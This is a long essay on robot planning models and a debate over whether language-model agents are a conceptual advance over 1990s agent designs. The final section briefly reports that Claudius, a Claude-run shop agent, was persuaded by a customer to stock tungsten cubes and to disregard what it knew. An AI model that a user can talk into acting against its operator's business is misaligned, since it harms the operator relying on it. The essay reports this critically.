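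According to Innovation Post, the new orchestrator, Gemini Robotics ER 2, is 91.3 percent accurate at detecting when an action should end, with an average error of just under a second. However, it correctly identifies which fifth of a task the robot has reached only 57.4 percent of the time. It can work out the next step while the robot is still carrying out the current one, which removes a pause that earlier systems needed. According to Dutchcowboys' *Gemini Robotics 2*, the orchestrator also adjusts the plan when a step fails, and DeepMind has a new test of whether a robot asks a person for help when it is unsure.

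DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5 in November. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots* reports success rates 30 to 100 percent higher than the previous version's in laboratory tests. In Mercedes-Benz factories, Apollo 2 robots sorted car parts with a 96 percent success rate. Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026) reports that the robots take loose parts from containers, arrange them on trays in the order needed for each car, and can correct deviations without human help.

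This is the best result so far for robots of this kind in real work, but the job is repetitive and the parts are known in advance. Kanishka Rao, a director at DeepMind, said closing the remaining 4 percent gap would be difficult. Carolina Parada, DeepMind's head of robotics, said developers have to choose between the highest accuracy on particular jobs and the ability to do many different ones. A robot that fetches drinks in unfamiliar kitchens needs that versatility.

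### Physical Intelligence: memory, pictures and coaching

Physical Intelligence, an American company that builds models for many kinds of robot, has concentrated on long household jobs. *MEM* (Torne, Pertsch and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can clean a kitchen or make a grilled cheese sandwich, which may require it to remember what it did up to fifteen minutes earlier. Storing all the video would make the robot too slow to react, so the system uses two kinds of memory.

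In a system from Torne and colleagues, a high-level policy chooses the next subtask and keeps a short written summary of events, such as which dishes it has put away. To create training examples, they gave a language model a list of subtasks, marked as successes or failures, and had it summarise whatever still mattered. A low-level policy controls the arms and sees only the last few seconds of video, or up to 54 seconds in some experiments. If the gripper misses a can, the policy can see how in the video and try a different grip. A policy that saw only the current image might repeat the failed movement.

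In the company's next model, instructions can include pictures as well as words. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) notes that "open the fridge door" doesn't specify how to hold the handle. A second network therefore generates an image of what the robot's cameras should see a moment later, with the gripper in the right place, and the action model moves the arm to match it. Robots of the 1990s could move until a camera's view matched a stored photograph, but someone had to take the photograph first. Generating the desired view, even of a kitchen the system has never seen, is a new way to represent a subgoal.

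Earlier developers mostly trained such models on good demonstrations, because a model trained on mistakes will imitate them too. Ai and colleagues included failures, but labelled each recording with its speed, quality and any mistakes. When the robot is working, the prompt specifies a fast, high-quality run without mistakes.

People can also teach the robot by talking to it. One person guided it through loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, one instruction at a time. Researchers can then train the high-level policy on such sessions, after which the robot does the job without a coach. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* reports that a pair of industrial arms folded T-shirts with an 80 percent success rate, although nobody had collected folding data for that robot. Experienced human operators did about as well on their first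 try at the task, controlling the same arms.

### What remains of the three layers

Much of this design resembles Gat's. The robots still have a slow part that decides what to do and a fast part that moves the arms, and the slow part still keeps more in memory. The main structural change is that the sequencer is no longer a separate program.

| Job | 1990s | 2022 | 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the steps | Search through actions described by people | Language model scores a fixed list of skills | Learned model writes steps in ordinary words |
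| Handling failures | Procedures written by people | Learned success detector reports to the language model | Learned models judge progress, revise the plan or change the grip |
| Moving | Behaviours written by people | Short learned skills | One learned model for many tasks |
| What people supply | Maps, action descriptions, procedures and behaviours | Skill list, sample plans, demonstrations and ratings | Demonstrations, labels and coaching |

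Faster hardware may explain part of this merger. Gat wrote in 1998 that the controller could in principle contain a planner if the planner were fast enough, but that nobody had managed this in realistic surroundings. Current orchestrators can both plan and handle failures partly because they can respond within the time a step takes. Some division remains, since the largest models are still too slow to control a hand directly. Gemini Robotics 2.5 runs on remote servers, which adds a delay.

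As with the agents that repair software, the clearer conceptual change is in where the robot's knowledge comes from. Better perception lets a robot see that a bottle has rolled away, but the robot must still choose whether to chase it, take another or ask for help. A model trained on data from the web already contains some knowledge that helps with that choice.

People still do a good deal of work for each new job, though much of it is now showing the robot what to do instead of programming it. Dutchcowboys reports that the smallest Gemini Robotics 2 model can adapt to a new robot body with fewer than 200 examples. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes a service that lets other companies upload data from their own robots and train the model further. Alfred's programmer needed only three days, so the newer method isn't always quicker for a single narrow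 job, but the same model can then do many others.

### Brooks's doubts about humanoids

Rodney Brooks, who once objected to central planning, argued in a 2025 essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, that companies such as Tesla and Figure will not make humanoid robots dexterous by training them on videos of people. A human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors, and videos record none of what they detect. People whose fingertips are numb take several times as long to pick up and light a match, even though they can see it.

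Brooks added that machine learning succeeded with speech and pictures only after engineers had spent decades learning how to record and prepare the data, and that nobody has done this for touch. He also considers full-sized walking robots dangerous to stand near, because they put a lot of energy into staying upright and could hurt someone if they fell. He expects the successful "humanoids" of the future to have wheels and specialised hands. In January 2026 he predicted that robots in practical use would remain far less dexterous than people beyond 2036. Brooks has a stake in this, since he co-founded a company that makes wheeled warehouse robots.

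Developers have addressed part of this by collecting touch data. According to Infobae, Gemini Robotics 2.5 was trained on 5,000 hours of recorded handling to give different robots a shared sense of touch. This supports Brooks's view that video alone is not enough, but weakens his prediction, because it suggests that the missing data can be collected. It is too early to tell whether 5,000 hours is close to enough.

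Another reply is that many useful jobs don't need a human sense of touch. Physical Intelligence's T-shirt-folding arms are an example, although they also support Brooks's point that a useful robot need not look like a person. Those who favour the human shape answer that homes and factories are built for human bodies. Apptronik, which makes Apollo 2, can cite the Mercedes-Benz factories, where its robots do a job that people used to do.

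The light-bulb results support Brooks, at least for now. Screwing in a bulb requires lining up the thread, which people do largely by feel, and Gemini Robotics 2 succeeded at the task about a third of the time. Even if version 2.5 doubled that rate, the robot would still fail more than a quarter of the time. The business evidence is also thin. In *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet*, Dina (2026) quotes the company as admitting that real-world applications "are not easy".

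Unlike his objection of 1991, Brooks's present doubts are about hands, touch and balance, and would stand even if the robot's plans were perfect.

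## The argument that agents today rest on the same concepts

Researchers who studied software agents in the 1990s often find today's agents familiar. From this familiarity one can build an argument that nothing conceptual has changed:

1. Today's agents have the structure that researchers described in the 1990s. They perceive, decide and act, and they have beliefs, goals and commitments.
2. Systems with the same structure rest on the same concepts.
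3. Computing power, data and better perception explain whatever has improved.
4. Therefore there has been no conceptual advance.

### Old ideas under a new name

Vicent Botti, an agent researcher at the Polytechnic University of Valencia, comes closest to defending the whole argument. In *Agentic AI and Multiagentic*, Botti (2025) first objects to the term "agentic AI", which companies present as something new. Since the mid-1990s, computer scientists have used "agent" for a program that acts autonomously, responds to changes, takes the initiative and deals with other agents. One of Botti's examples is a home energy system that IBM describes as agentic AI, which saves energy by coordinating separate agents for the thermostat, the lights and the appliances. Researchers have long called this a multi-agent system. A language model that divides up a job and starts other agents to do the parts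 reminds Botti of hierarchical task planning, in which a planner breaks large tasks into smaller ones.

In *Agentic AI y Multiagentic*, Botti (2026) develops this into a general argument by describing agents at three levels. The conceptual level covers the properties that make something an agent, the architectural level its internal structure, and the technological level the techniques that make it work. Botti thinks language models have mainly changed the technology. The concept of an agent doesn't depend on how the agent reasons, so it stays the same when a language model replaces logic. Botti also matches the parts of a BDI agent to those of a language-model agent. Beliefs correspond to embeddings, the lists of numbers in which a model represents its context, desires to prompts, and intentions to the sequences of actions that the model generates. In an English paper, Botti calls this continuity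 "conceptual invariance".

The best evidence for continuity is that people keep reinventing old solutions. In Robohub's *AIhub coffee corner* (2025), a discussion among five researchers, Sarit Kraus mentions a recent paper that reinvented Contract Nets for language models. In a Contract Net, which dates from 1980, an agent announces a task, other agents bid, and the best bidder gets the contract. If a method from 1980 solves a problem that language-model agents have now, they must have something important in common with earlier agents.

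Sanmay Das compares today's agents to the "softbots" of the early 1990s, programs that chose and ran commands on Unix computers by themselves. "It's really no different," Das says. But in the same discussion, Das says that language models are almost entirely different from what agent researchers had in mind, and that nobody in the field expected them. Older agents usually had an explicit model of the world, so their designers could say what it meant for the agent to pursue a goal. Das's remarks are compatible because the idea of a program that pursues a goal by itself is old, even though the way it works out what to do has changed.

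Virginia and Frank Dignum of Umeå University take a milder view in *Agentifying Agentic AI* (2025). They agree that the problems are old, but argue that the older tools supply things the new agents lack. Suppose I want to avoid a visitor, and my software assistant asks the host's assistant when the visitor will arrive. In a formal language for agents, my assistant can send a request that means "tell me if you already know". If it asks in ordinary English, the host's assistant may try to help by contacting the visitor and explaining who wants to know.

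Dignum and Dignum admit that the older agents often lacked the knowledge to act, because people had to add all of the agents' intelligence by hand. They propose starting with a traditional agent and letting a language model do particular jobs inside it, while the agent checks the results. This is plausible, but the paper reports no experiment that compares such a hybrid with an ordinary language-model agent.

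### A thermostat, two clocks and a box

Botti uses a thermostat to illustrate the cycle of perceiving, thinking and acting, and a thermostat also fits Rao and Georgeff's loop. If the same structure always meant the same concepts, there would have been no new ideas about agents since the thermostat, and STRIPS, BDI and language models would not count as advances. Botti is unlikely to accept that conclusion, since the same paper praises the sophisticated tools that agent researchers had developed by the early 2000s.

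The argument describes agents too generally to show progress, and the same problem would arise with clocks. A pendulum clock and an atomic clock both have something that oscillates steadily, a mechanism that counts the oscillations and a display. But the atomic clock depends on quantum physics, which no seventeenth-century clockmaker knew, and a description general enough to fit every clock leaves out such advances.

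In Botti's diagram of an agent, a box with a question mark sits between perception and action. Botti explains that the techniques for choosing goals and working out actions go inside the box. Most of the correction of plans during execution therefore happens there too, so comparing two agents without looking inside the box can't show whether any of these three processes has changed.

A more detailed comparison looks like this:

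| | BDI agent of the 1990s | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Facts that a programmer can read and edit | Text in the record, and whatever the model learned in training |
| Options | Plans from a library, with conditions that people wrote | Text that the model generates |
| Commitment | An explicit rule for keeping or dropping intentions | Usually no separate rule; the prompt and training decide |

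Some older systems made even more of these concepts explicit. *Responsibility Boundaries for Agentic Systems* (2026) cites 2APL, an agent programming language with separate rules for generating plans and for repairing them.

The structures differ at this level of detail. Dignum and Dignum point out that language-model agents typically have no explicit beliefs or intentions and no mechanism for commitment. This complicates Botti's matching of parts. A BDI agent's intentions commit it to a course of action, but a language model can generate a sequence of actions and then not follow it. A prompt also corresponds to more than a desire, because it may contain facts, a finished plan and instructions about when to stop.

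Botti could reply that an agent need not store its beliefs explicitly. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, whom Botti cites, argued in 1971 that we may treat a system as having beliefs and desires if this helps us predict what it will do. Language-model agents meet this standard, but so does a thermostat, so meeting it is weak evidence that old and new agents contain the same concepts. Shared explicit beliefs and commitments would be stronger evidence, but most language-model agents don't have them. The argument therefore works only if "structure" means whatever makes a system predictable as an agent in one step and explicit beliefs and commitments in another.

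*Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?* (2025) describes a more basic doubt about the first premise. Critics deny that systems built on language models have any goals apart from their prompts. But BDI agents also got their goals from people, so the source of the goals doesn't distinguish new agents from old ones.

The claim of continuity is more convincing for the harness that runs the model in a loop. *From Prompt-Response to Goal-Directed Systems* (2026) argues that a system behaves like an agent because of this loop, not any single answer from the model. A harness change that preserved GPT-6 Astra's reasoning between moves greatly improved its score on ARC-AGI-3, and a programmer in 1999 could have understood that change. But better models also raised scores enormously, even in the standard setup.

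### Whether data and faster machines explain the rest

If the planner FF had a computer from 2026 and all the text on the web, it would search faster but couldn't use the text, because it accepts only formal descriptions of actions. It would need a method for working out from ordinary sentences that a locked door needs a key. Data and computing power don't supply that method by themselves. People needed a new idea to develop it, so "more data" is not an alternative to new ideas.

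Researchers knew long ago that they lacked such a method. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) describes the *knowledge acquisition bottleneck* as the main obstacle to the wider use of knowledge-based systems. These programs applied if-then rules that engineers had collected from human experts. They could be very good at narrow jobs, such as diagnosing blood infections in the case of MYCIN, but they failed on questions that their rules didn't cover, and adding rules was slow manual work. Doyle and Dean also listed broad and deep knowledge among the core challenges for AI in 1996. If a new method makes progress on a problem that the field considered central, the field seems to have gained more than additional data.

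Botti concedes most of this. A language model can take an arbitrary instruction, break it into steps and write the code or text to carry them out. Botti calls this "a leap in capability" over a BDI agent with a fixed library of plans, and says it wasn't reliably possible before deep learning. The remaining disagreement is largely about what "conceptual advance" means. Botti classes the leap as technological because it leaves the definition of an agent unchanged, but it is also a conceptual advance if a new source of knowledge counts as one.

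A defender of the argument might answer that learning was not new either. TD-Gammon learned to evaluate positions in the 1990s, and a researcher in 1999 could easily have imagined a program that learned about doors by reading. But imagining such a program is different from knowing how to build it, just as Doyle and Dean did not invent the household robot they wanted by describing it.

The designs of the 1990s were better than language models at retaining new facts. A knowledge-based system has an operation, usually called "Tell", that adds a fact permanently. Bădică and colleagues point out that language models have no proper equivalent. Suppose someone tells the delivery robot that a door will be locked all week. If the robot is a BDI agent, it adds this to its beliefs, and every later plan can take it into account. If it runs on a language model, it can use the fact only while the sentence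 is in its record, unless the harness saves a note for later. Retraining the model to add this one fact would be far too expensive.

### The bitter lesson

An influential essay, *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), seems to support crediting the progress to faster computers. Sutton concludes from seventy years of AI research that general methods that exploit computing power beat methods built on human knowledge. He calls this lesson bitter because researchers dislike losing to methods that don't use their expertise. In a 1970s speech-recognition competition, entries that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods that used far more computation. Sutton sees the same pattern in chess, Go and computer vision. Building in knowledge helps at first, but then progress levels off, while computers keep getting cheaper.

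Chess is a weaker example than the essay suggests, because Deep Blue combined its enormous search with hand-written rules for scoring positions. Go and speech recognition are better examples.

Still, computing power can be necessary for an advance without fully explaining it, and Sutton doesn't dismiss ideas in the essay. He names two kinds of method that seem to keep improving with more computation, search and learning, and people had to invent particular ways of doing both. The winners of the speech competition relied on hidden Markov models, a mathematical idea. A faster machine would not have turned a rule about the vocal tract into a statistical model. Sutton's lesson is about which ideas benefit most from faster machines, and the SAT experiment showed a similar pattern, with new solvers gaining much more from new hardware than old ones did.

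One can object to Sutton that a general method of learning is not a theory of goals or plans. Rao and Georgeff could state a rule for when a single-minded agent should drop an intention, and they could derive its consequences. A developer who rewards a language model for finishing tasks gets an agent that drops some goals and keeps others, but no account of when it should drop them. This would probably not trouble Sutton. He describes the contents of minds as "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and advises designers to build in only methods that can discover this complexity. If he is right, a short theory of planning may not exist, and it would be a mistake to wait for one.

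Sutton's advice has held up well for getting work done. Language models now solve planning problems and repair software, although nobody has a good theory of how they do it. That gap matters more when people need to predict or check what an agent will do. JPL could prove that the Onboard Planner always finishes, but no one can prove anything comparable about a language-model agent on an open-ended job.

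Sutton also does not think that language models have settled the matter. The host of Dwarkesh Podcast's *Richard Sutton* summarises his position as being that language models can't learn on the job, so however large they become, a new design that learns continually will replace them. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports Sutton's estimate that language models represent about a quarter of intelligence. Sutton and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. Today's models do learn partly from the results of their own attempts, through reinforcement learning, but most of this happens before anyone uses them. Anyone who accepts Sutton's view has reason to expect further conceptual advances.

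### Hierarchical planning

A separate, more specific claim is that language models have made no progress on *hierarchical planning*, which means planning tasks that contain smaller tasks. Making a sandwich, for example, includes getting bread, which includes walking to the kitchen. Because this claim names a particular ability, evidence can count against it much more directly than against a claim about structure.

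Hierarchies matter because they reduce the computation needed for planning. Suppose a job takes 12 actions and there are 10 possible actions at each step. A planner that considers every sequence has to check a trillion of them. If it can first divide the job into three stages of four actions and plan each stage separately, it has to check only 30,000. The saving depends on choosing stages that fit together. For example, a planner that has found the best route to the kitchen to get bread still has to change its higher-level plan if there is no bread there.

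Planning programs have used hierarchies since the 1970s, but people specified how each kind of task breaks down into smaller ones. Getting a program to find the breakdown itself is harder. Researchers have tried to do this with reinforcement learning at several levels, but they have not found a general solution.

The claim of "no progress" is too strong when judged by that problem. An agent that repairs software divides a request into steps that nobody gave it, and changes its task list when one step causes problems elsewhere. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya, 2026) describes a system called ReAcTree that repeatedly splits tasks into smaller ones. Physical Intelligence's robot makes a grilled cheese sandwich.

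It is easier to defend the weaker claim that language models, like the older planners, get much of their hierarchy from people, although nobody has to write one out for each new job any more. Language models were trained on many recipes, manuals and project plans in which people had already divided jobs into steps. Physical Intelligence's developers decided that their robot would plan on two levels, and their training examples came with the subtasks marked. There is much less evidence that an agent can discover useful levels in an activity that nobody has described.

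### The claim that this is a new paradigm

Other researchers claim the opposite. Arunkumar and colleagues call language-model agents a "third paradigm", after agents that follow hand-written rules and agents that learn a policy by trial and error. *Agentic AI Frameworks* (2025) says that modern agents "fundamentally differ" from BDI agents because they use language models as versatile reasoning engines.

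The formal definition that Arunkumar and colleagues give looks surprisingly traditional. It starts from a *partially observable* Markov decision process, in which the agent can't see the whole state. At each time t, the agent goes through four steps:

1. *Perceive:* Oₜ = Φ(Sₜ). The agent receives an observation O of part of the state S.
2. *Remember:* Mₜ = μ(Mₜ₋₁, Oₜ, Zₜ₋₁, Eₜ₋₁). It updates its memory M using the observation, its previous reasoning Z and the feedback E from its last action.
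3. *Think:* Zₜ ~ P(Zₜ | Mₜ, Oₜ; θ). It generates new reasoning, which may include a plan.
4. *Act:* Aₜ ~ π(Aₜ | Zₜ, Mₜ; θ). It chooses an action A.

The sign ~ means that the agent draws its reasoning or action from possibilities with different probabilities, and θ stands for the numbers the language model learned in training. At the locked door, the delivery robot would see that the door is still shut, record that pushing failed, write that the caretaker may have a key, and go to find the caretaker.

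A BDI agent fits the same four steps. Its memory holds beliefs and intentions, it thinks by choosing among options, and its choices can have a probability of 1. AI researchers were already using partially observable decision processes in the 1990s. Arunkumar and colleagues contrast the agent's changing memory with reinforcement-learning agents that have none, but PRS already had a changing memory in 1987. Almost everything new is in θ, which belongs inside the box that Botti marks with a question mark. The two sides largely agree about the loop but disagree about whether new contents for the box amount to a new paradigm.

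Some claims of novelty go too far. *Robust, Observable, and Evolvable Agentic Systems Engineering* (2025) credits ReAct, the method of alternating reasoning and action, with introducing the first modern agent paradigm capable of thinking, making decisions and carrying out complex tasks. Except for the word "modern", this description also fits the earlier Remote Agent quite well.

Many systems sold as agents are also more conventional than the name suggests. In the Robohub discussion, Tom Dietterich says that virtually all "agentic systems" have no more autonomy than a regular computer program. Engineers find that one language model handles a long job poorly, so they divide the job into a chain of calls. Arunkumar and colleagues describe a similar trend, in which developers specify the permitted sequence of stages and let the model make only local decisions. This resembles the hand-written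 sequencer of a 1990s robot. Some agents do choose their own next step, such as a model that repairs software in a simple loop.

The better argument for a new paradigm is that one language model can do many kinds of job. It can repair a booking program, choose steps for a robot and play an unfamiliar game, whereas an agent with hand-written rules needs new rules for each kind of job, and an agent that learned by trial and error usually needs new training. Designers' daily work has therefore changed from writing rules or training policies to writing prompts, connecting tools and organising the model's work. The philosopher Thomas Kuhn, who made the word "paradigm" popular, used it partly for the shared examples that show scientists how to work on a problem. In that sense there is a new paradigm. But Kuhn also thought that a new paradigm changes which problems scientists consider important,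 and those have changed less, because an agent still has to decide which goals to keep and notice when a plan has failed.

Michael Littman makes a similar point in the Robohub discussion by comparing language models to a powerful new programming language. The models let people write agents they struggled to write before, but don't by themselves solve the hard problems of agent design. Littman's example is Claudius, a version of Claude that Anthropic put in charge of a small online shop. Claudius could order products, set prices and talk to customers, and someone persuaded it to stock tungsten cubes. The proposed fixes sounded to Littman like problems that agent researchers had worked on for decades.

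Das describes an older kind of automated shopkeeping, in which two booksellers on Amazon used simple programs to set their prices. One program charged 10 percent more than the other shop, and the other charged 99 percent of the first shop's price. Each round multiplied the prices by 1.10 × 0.99, or about 1.09, until an old biology textbook cost $17 million. Neither program had information about what a textbook is worth. A language model has that information and would probably have detected the absurd price long before it reached $1 million. Claudius had plenty of information about what shops sell, but a customer persuaded it not to use it.
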